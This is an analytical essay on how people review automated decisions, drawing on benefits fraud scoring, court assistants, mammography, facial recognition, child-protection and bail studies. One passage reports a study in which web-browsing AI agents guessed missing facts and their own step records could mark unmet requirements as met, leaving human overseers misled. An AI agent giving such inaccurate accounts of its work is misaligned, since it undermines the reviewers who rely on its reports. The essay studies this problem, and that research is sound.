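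The Dutch official knew that the system had flagged the family as a risk, but not why, and so could not check whether it was right. An official in this position could investigate the whole claim from the beginning, which takes much longer than checking one doubtful point, or could treat the flag itself as grounds for suspicion. DWP staff who check advance requests don't see the reason for a referral either, but they can infer little about the claimant from it because the referrals include a random control group.

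Nationality often contributed to a high score. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official who had seen this on the screen might have realised that it was no evidence about the family's childcare costs. But that would have been an objection to the model, and an official reviewing one family's file had no power to change it. Amnesty International adds that the model adapted over time without meaningful human oversight, so it increasingly flagged people of other nationalities more often than Dutch nationals.

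The authorities suspended the benefits of parents they were investigating and could impose heavy fines. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, puts the number of parents and caregivers falsely accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. Many fell into debt or lost their jobs, and some lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage. Better explanations might not have prevented this, because EDRi also describes false accusations as common practice within the tax authorities. Still, a person was supposed to check the case of each family the software flagged before the authorities acted.

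Repairing the damage has also taken a great deal of reviewers' time. In September 2026, one foundation that handles claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government had also promised to reassess the files of all affected families whose children the authorities had removed from their homes. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported the same month that the government would not do this for the time being.

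The finance ministry also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims under the compensation scheme and paid each of them €30,000 or more, according to sources of the newspaper NRC cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The article also reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about these errors, and that the errors delayed help for real victims. Totals based on the number of recognised victims may therefore overstate how many families the original decisions harmed.

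*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a November 2026 judgment in a case that the children of one affected parent brought. The court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for the harm the children had suffered.

### Explanations and evidence

Experiments give reasons for caution about the remedy the Dutch case suggests, which is to tell reviewers why the system produced its output. Worledge and colleagues cite three studies, from 2021 to 2025, in which explanations made people more likely to rely on wrong recommendations. They also cite work showing that an explanation written by a language model may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A reviewer can find such an explanation convincing without learning anything more about the case.

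An explanation of the output is different from evidence about the person. "The score is high because of income and nationality" explains the output. "The claim is for 40 hours of childcare a week, but the nursery's invoice shows 20" is evidence about the person that an official can look up, and it would be true or false whatever the software produced.

Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court that provides this kind of evidence. For each legal requirement, a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Another part of the program searches for them in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations and tables. The reviewer can open the page where each one appears.

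To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often (about 94% of the time, compared with about 88%) and spent 25.9% less time per requirement. They made almost 50% fewer mistakes than students without it.

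With the assistant, the students found more defects without wrongly rejecting more valid cases. On the requirements serious enough to block a judgment, unaided students rejected 8 of 11 defective cases and students with the assistant rejected 9. Wrong rejections of valid cases on these requirements fell from 18% to 9%. The largest change was in spotting requests for more money than the original complaint had asked for. Students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. There were few defects of each kind, and on one requirement the assisted students caught one fewer than the unaided students.

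The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although in a few cases they followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students had reached the right answer. Students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result was better than the average in the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues.

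The experiment does not show how much the citations helped, because no group received recommendations without them. Some of the gain must come from the assistant's accuracy, which was higher than the unaided students' on every requirement. The students were new to this work, had more time than court staff and used the assistant for only one session. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may rely on the assistant too much or too little after weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study with the court. If the assistant cut the 14.1-minute review by a quarter, the review would still take more than twice the four minutes staff have now.

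*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, in this case mostly by browsing the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants saw a long record of the agent's steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants identified only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what a correct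 answer required and what the agent had assumed, although the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with highlighted screenshots and links into the full record. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old (3.6).

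The published averages show that the two extra right judgments came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. They rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, but missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both. With 12 participants, the gains in speed and accuracy could both be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in confidence about missed errors is only slightly stronger.

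The results probably differed because the two displays gave people different things to check. A citation in the court assistant leads to a document that was in the file before the AI read it, and a student who opens the page can see the date of the last payment. The agent display repeated the agent's own account of its work, so participants who checked the answer against the checklist were partly checking it against that account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

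The contrast is an imperfect test because people in the agent study could also open the websites and search for the answer. Many did, with both displays, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have narrowed the difference in accuracy. The tasks also differed, since a student can establish that a document is missing from a finite court file, while participants checking the open web could confirm individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source.

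For a reviewer of benefit claims or insurance denials, the safer design therefore links each point to a record the system did not write and makes it easy to look for records the system left out. The record also has to be independent of everyone with an interest in the result. In the Los Angeles cases, the companies seeking payment had filed the documents. The assistant can help a reviewer find contradictions between a company's papers, but if the papers are consistent and the defendant has already paid the debt, a reviewer with perfect citations will still approve the judgment.

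## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Reviewers with the time, documents and skill to find an error may still let it through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking independently. Green, drawing on research by Skitka and colleagues (1999) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker refuses a claim that software marked as fraudulent, even though the file contains genuine payslips. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a nurse sends home a seriously ill patient whom the software rated as low risk.

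### How an output changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who already has an answer on the screen can accept it once nothing obvious contradicts it, rather than search the file for an answer as they would have to if deciding alone. This is more tempting when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI output when it was harder to verify.

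In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool did not mark. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) when working alone, but 39% (between five and six) with the tool. The missed cancers were errors of omission, because the tool had not prompted the readers to act.

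In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers also looked around slightly less with AI, fixing their eyes on a new point 0.44 times a second rather than 0.47. That difference, about one fixation every half minute, seems too small to account for so many missed cancers. Perhaps the readers looked at the right place but took the missing mark as a sign that the area was harmless. Every reader also worked without AI first, so some other difference between the two sessions could explain the results.

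Looking at less of the image helps when the AI's marks are in the right places and does harm when they are not. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

An output can also act as an anchor, pulling a reviewer's own estimate towards it. A caseworker who would have put a family's risk at 3 out of 10 might settle on 6 after seeing the system's 8, and might read an ambiguous note in the file as a warning. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which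 gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% for the suggestions. But the gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help from right ones. The radiologists rated no mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. They also never saw the same ratings presented as a colleague's opinion, which might have swayed them just as much.

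A score can affect a decision even when the reviewer does not follow it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to check outputs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator cannot follow the machine's work in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Automation also removes the routine cases on which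 operators would practise, so they may be less skilled when a difficult case arrives.

### When following the system is reasonable

A reviewer who usually follows a reliable system may be acting on good evidence. Suppose a doctor correctly labels 80% of heart recordings as "normal" or "abnormal", a system correctly labels 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Because there are only two possible labels, either the doctor or the system must be right whenever they disagree. In 1,000 recordings, only the system is right in 192 and only the doctor is right in 32. The system is therefore right in 86% of their disagreements, and a doctor with no other information should follow it.

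If the system's accuracy falls to 50%, the doctor is right in 80% of the disagreements and should stop following it. Following the system and relying on the doctor's own judgment work equally well when the two are equally accurate. A doctor's certainty also varies from case to case. If the system is right 96% of the time, the doctor should overrule it only when more than 96% sure.

Automation bias is relying on a system more than the evidence of its accuracy supports. It is hard to identify from a single decision, because a reasonable doctor and a biased one could both accept the same wrong answer. Reasonable reliance is also a problem for review, because a reviewer who always follows a system more accurate than they are corrects none of its errors.

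Doctors also need to know how accurate the system is now, and that can change without anyone telling them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether they would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

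Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so they would have gained by following it more. In the last block every AI recommendation was wrong, so participants corrected 58% of its errors. Most did not notice that the AI had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

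Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their choice. Over the experiment, they became less confident in their first answers, although these did not become significantly less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. The procedure, as described, did not tell participants which answers were correct, so they could not tell from a disagreement whether they or the AI had made a mistake.

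The failure in the experiment was more extreme than most real ones. A working system is unlikely to go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. But doctors in a clinic can examine the patient and may later learn whether a diagnosis was right.

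### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a police watchlist and alerts officers when two images are similar enough. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. Officers in a control room were supposed to compare the two images and reject any match that did not look credible before colleagues stopped anyone. The system produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and treated 26 as credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist.

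Green cites a later publication by Fussey and Murray for the finding that police "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the matches, judging them correct at three times the actual rate. That figure compares the 26 matches that officers found credible with the eight that proved correct. But nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts or of the four people lost in the crowd, so more than eight matches may have been correct. If all 16 rejections were right, officers filtered out 16 of 30 wrong alerts, excluding the four lost people. That assumption is generous, because in one case in Romford the control room rejected a match that proved correct when officers on the street stopped the person anyway.

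Some of the officers' behaviour looks like automation bias. They accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. Officers had been told at briefings never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer also described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

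Other mistakes had more to do with how the police organised the review. People could walk past the waiting officers within seconds of an alert, and radios failed. At one deployment, the policy was to intervene when officers in the control room disagreed. In Romford, officers with handheld devices received an alert at the same time as the control room. Plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room correctly rejected the match, but only after he had been stopped.

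The technology has since improved greatly. The local news site South East Londoner puts the rate of false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. At the later rate, an officer who accepted every alert would be right more than 99 times in 100, so acting on one would usually be reasonable. The police also give a figure of 0.0003%, but this divides false alerts by all the faces scanned, so it doesn't show how likely a particular alert is to be right. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

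Even a rare false alert can be serious if officers discount the person's evidence that it is wrong. In February 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who later brought a legal challenge. South East Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. If that is accurate, the officers made an error of commission that his documents gave them the means to correct. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the police say that trained officers assess alerts on the ground and that the technology "never replaces professional judgement".

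### What a low override rate can mean

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and some feared their supervisors' reaction. The EDPS adds that clerks had little training or guidance on when to override the tool.

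Very different reviews can produce the same override rate, so such a low rate doesn't prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping. Green describes official guidance that comes close to treating it as proof, by warning that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The override rate includes both errors that clerks corrected and correct decisions that they spoiled. In the notation of the error formula, it is e·d + (1 − e)f. Each row of this table describes 10,000 profiles of which clerks change 100.

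| Wrong profiles before review | What the clerks change | Wrong profiles after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All 100 wrong profiles, which they correct | 0 |
| 500 | 100 right profiles, which they make wrong | 600 |
| 2,000 | 100 of the wrong profiles, which they correct | 1,900 |

An agency needs an independent check of a sample of cases, including cases where the clerk agreed with the system, to tell which row it is in. A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous. London officers rejected 38% of alerts and still stopped the wrong person most of the time.

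Override statistics also miss some uses of discretion. The Berlin research institute HIIG describes research in which many Polish clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who adjusted the profile by choosing which answers to enter would get the desired result without an override, so the records would show the clerk agreeing with the computer. That could help a jobseeker whom the categories did not fit, or steer someone away from support they needed.

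The reasons AlgorithmWatch gives for the low rate in Poland are good evidence that review was weak there, and better evidence than the rate itself. A clerk with no time to examine a profile might accept it without particularly trusting computers.

### Reviewers who reject or select advice

People also reject good automated advice, which is called algorithm aversion. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* summarises early studies in which people preferred human decisions even after learning that an algorithm made better ones. Later studies found that non-experts preferred the algorithm's decisions but experts did not. An agency may therefore employ both kinds of reviewer, or the same person may defer to the algorithm on one task and resist it on another.

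Cardiologists in one experiment resisted an AI's advice when deferring to it would have helped. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of a heart valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI correctly gave all of these cases a high probability of severe disease, but with its help the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the mistakes involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and the cardiologists kept making them even when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis. They did read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI.

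Experiments on public decisions also give reason to doubt that people generally defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others received identical advice from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, however, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged. This is selective adherence, the tendency to favor advice that fits what one already believes.

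Selective adherence is a particular danger for review because the reviewer lets through the biased outputs that review is supposed to catch. An official who already suspects families with foreign names will find a high risk score for such a family convincing, but may question the same score for a family with a Dutch name. The official's override rate could still look normal. But the evidence for selective adherence is limited. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, with civil servants, did not find it. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently broken, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

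Their results differ from those of Goulas and colleagues, who found that Greek teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an algorithm had set them. The studies also differ in task and country, so neither shows whether caseworkers generally trust a computer more than a colleague. It makes little difference to someone wrongly refused whether the reviewer deferred to software in particular or would have deferred to anyone.

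Reviewers may also accept an output because it suits their employer. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

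### Advice from language models

Older systems typically gave a score or a category, whereas a language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Such a test would need to present the same wrong advice with and without a fluent argument.

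Two studies suggest that language models can mislead experts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a recent model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong. In a study by Leon and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* summarises, surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 complicated heart cases and could revise their ratings after seeing experts' reference answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. This means they had been too lenient more often than too strict, although they left about nine in ten ratings unchanged.

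The law students who tested the Los Angeles court assistant caught most of a language model's mistakes. They could compare each recommendation with a quotation from the file, whereas the surgeons at first had only their own knowledge. This fits the earlier point that people defer more when checking is harder, but the groups and their tasks differ in many other ways.

### Training, warnings and deciding first

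The simplest ways to make reviewers more careful are training and instructions to verify the output, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after both. Professional experience doesn't reliably protect reviewers either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were often misled, and experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment.

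A general warning that the system makes mistakes does not help a reviewer find them. It may also conflict with the reason for using the system. Green criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for giving judges conflicting guidance by praising the accuracy of a criminal risk score while requiring that a list of its problems accompany it. London officers heard a similar mix of praise and warnings at their briefings.

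Confidence scores could direct reviewers' attention to the cases where the system is least sure. Dratsch suggests them in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment tested none of these. A score helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and Yorke's experiment with policy topics showed that this condition can fail badly. Someone reading a mammogram also gets no warning of a cancer if the tool displays nothing when its suspicion is low. Explanations can backfire too. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, wrong treatment recommendations reduced accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

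Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the output did not reduce overreliance in the heart-sound experiment, although earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had suggested that forcing people to think in this way could. The reasoning is that reviewers who have to search the file and form their own view can compare it with the system's, which should reduce anchoring. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and no overall difference between them, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but the experiment showed no sign of a benefit.

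The order of steps could not solve the participants' main problem, which was knowing whom to believe when they disagreed with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer could still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. Deciding first also lets an agency store the initial answers and, if it later learns the truth, see how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgment. It could not learn this from the final decisions alone.

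Designers can also change which errors reach the reviewer. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers correctly cleared 39% of 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should above all reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. However, a more sensitive tool would probably display more marks, and readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over images with none. The advice also may not apply to benefits or policing, where a false mark can delay a payment or lead to a street stop before anyone dismisses it.

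Schlicker and colleagues would give part of the task to hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once. A doctor who disagrees with the AI about three recordings in a row can't easily tell who is wrong, but a hospital that sees the same disagreement among 40 doctors has much better grounds for suspecting the AI.

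## What happens when reviewers overrule the system

Reviewers who do not simply accept the system's output still have to know when to override it. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right, and studies of real overrides have reached opposite results. The most favourable evidence comes from workers at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, and the least favourable from bail judges in an American city.

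### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, meaning that a social worker will investigate the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a risk score that the county began showing call workers in August 2016. One statistical model estimates how likely the county is to place a child outside the home, and another how likely someone is to report the child again. Both use public records on everyone involved in the report, including earlier child-welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report.

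The worker also knows what the caller said and can look up the county's records. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some families who did have a history. Workers had therefore seen wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

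Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests that many of these families had problems that the displayed score didn't reflect.

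The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers overrode the label on 34% of all reports labelled mandatory and on 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The other 57% of the mistakenly labelled reports still led to an investigation, although what the caller said may have justified some of these. Below the top range of scores, workers showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

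This fault was also easier to catch than most, because workers could still read the right information in the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If the designers had chosen a bad target for the model, the records would not have revealed it.

### Comparing racial gaps

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compare the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated an analysis they had published earlier that year. The table uses the corrected figures, which leave out reports where workers had no choice.

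| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, screening in all high-risk scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, screening in only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap was 10.8 points narrower when workers used the tool than it would have been if every child with a high-risk score had been screened in. This could be partly because workers investigated fewer than half of the children, whereas the tool alone would have led to investigations of 58%. But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since even a much stricter cut-off would have left a wider gap than the workers did (last row).

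However, the workers' decisions barely changed from their earlier ones. They kept the tool from widening the existing gap but did not use it to narrow that gap. Neither comparison shows whether a gap of 7.1 points is fair, because judging that would require knowing how many children in each group needed an investigation.

The two analyses gave different results on accuracy. In the first, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were right 2 points more often (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also doubted the measure, which counts a decision as right if it matches the outcome the tool is designed to predict. An investigation can itself change whether a child later enters care, and the workers were not trying to predict that outcome.

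### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided whether to release people awaiting trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

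A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

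The results from Allegheny County and the bail courts are compatible, because a reviewer could be good at spotting a tool's errors and still fail to improve on a tool that works as intended. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether workers in Allegheny County noticed when the tool had miscalculated, while Angelova and colleagues examined whether bail judges made better decisions than a working algorithm.

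### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers lack the outcomes of many of the overrides they want to assess. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. If a hotline worker screens out a family, the agency may never learn of any harm to the child.

In the bail study, the effect of a judge's discretion is

M(judge) − M(algorithm)

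where M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and M(algorithm) is the rate among an equal number of people with the lowest risk scores. The court's records give the first rate but not the second, because some of the people with low scores were in jail.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing rate by comparing judges. A defendant's judge depends largely on the shift, so judges on similar shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among their defendants is roughly what it would be if everyone were released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if every defendant had been released. They then repeated the calculation for defendants with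 risk scores below various cutoffs.

The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. If the estimate is right, the people in jail were on average less likely to misbehave than those the judges released, though the difference is close to the margin of error.

The result depends heavily on this comparison between judges. Without it, researchers could only make best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the same assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse.

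Experiments can avoid some of the problem by using past cases with known outcomes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. They also used the score in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

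These results show that a racial gap can come from how people use a score, even when everyone sees the same score. They are weaker evidence of how well judges perform, because the participants had no legal training and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. The outcomes of the cases were also known only because a real judge had released the defendants.

Another solution is to measure outcomes with records that cover everyone. Grimon and Mills (2025) did this in *Better Together*, a randomised trial with child-protection workers in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would remove a child from home within two years. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation. The researchers used statewide hospital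 records to follow 4,681 children, whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

Children whose cases went to teams with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams had no scores (p = 0.068). They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. They seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate, since investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score.

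In the trial, teams sometimes decided not to investigate a family with the highest score, 20. The children in these families later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 more when it had. This suggests that teams who overrode a score of 20 often had good reason, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

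The law did not allow the researchers to test the tool alone, so they estimated how it would have done. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, workers with the score did slightly better than the tool alone when an investigation was assumed to have a realistic effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that workers with the score did better than the tool alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that the score helped them.

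### Information, experience and feedback

The child-protection workers knew what the caller had just reported, which bore directly on their decision and which their tools did not use. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before they had spoken to the defendant or the lawyers and before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but all the judges received these facts and only a few benefited from them.

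Angelova and colleagues tested how the judges used this extra information. They built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from only the data available to the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than the predicted ones, so the extra information must have helped them. The weaker judges' actual decisions were less accurate than the predicted ones, which suggests that the extra information made their decisions worse. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

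Giving reviewers more information can therefore make their decisions worse if they do not know which parts of it matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, but did not test this training.

Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely than other bail judges to be in the better group, though this estimate comes from only 62 judges. The researchers speculate that police work may accustom people to deciding fast without considering alternatives. No other characteristic made a detectable difference, including years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm.

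A different kind of experience may have helped in Allegheny County, where the workers had practised making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the county adopted the tool would catch its mistakes equally well, but they could not determine this from their study. If newer workers would catch fewer mistakes, the county's good results could fade as experienced workers leave.

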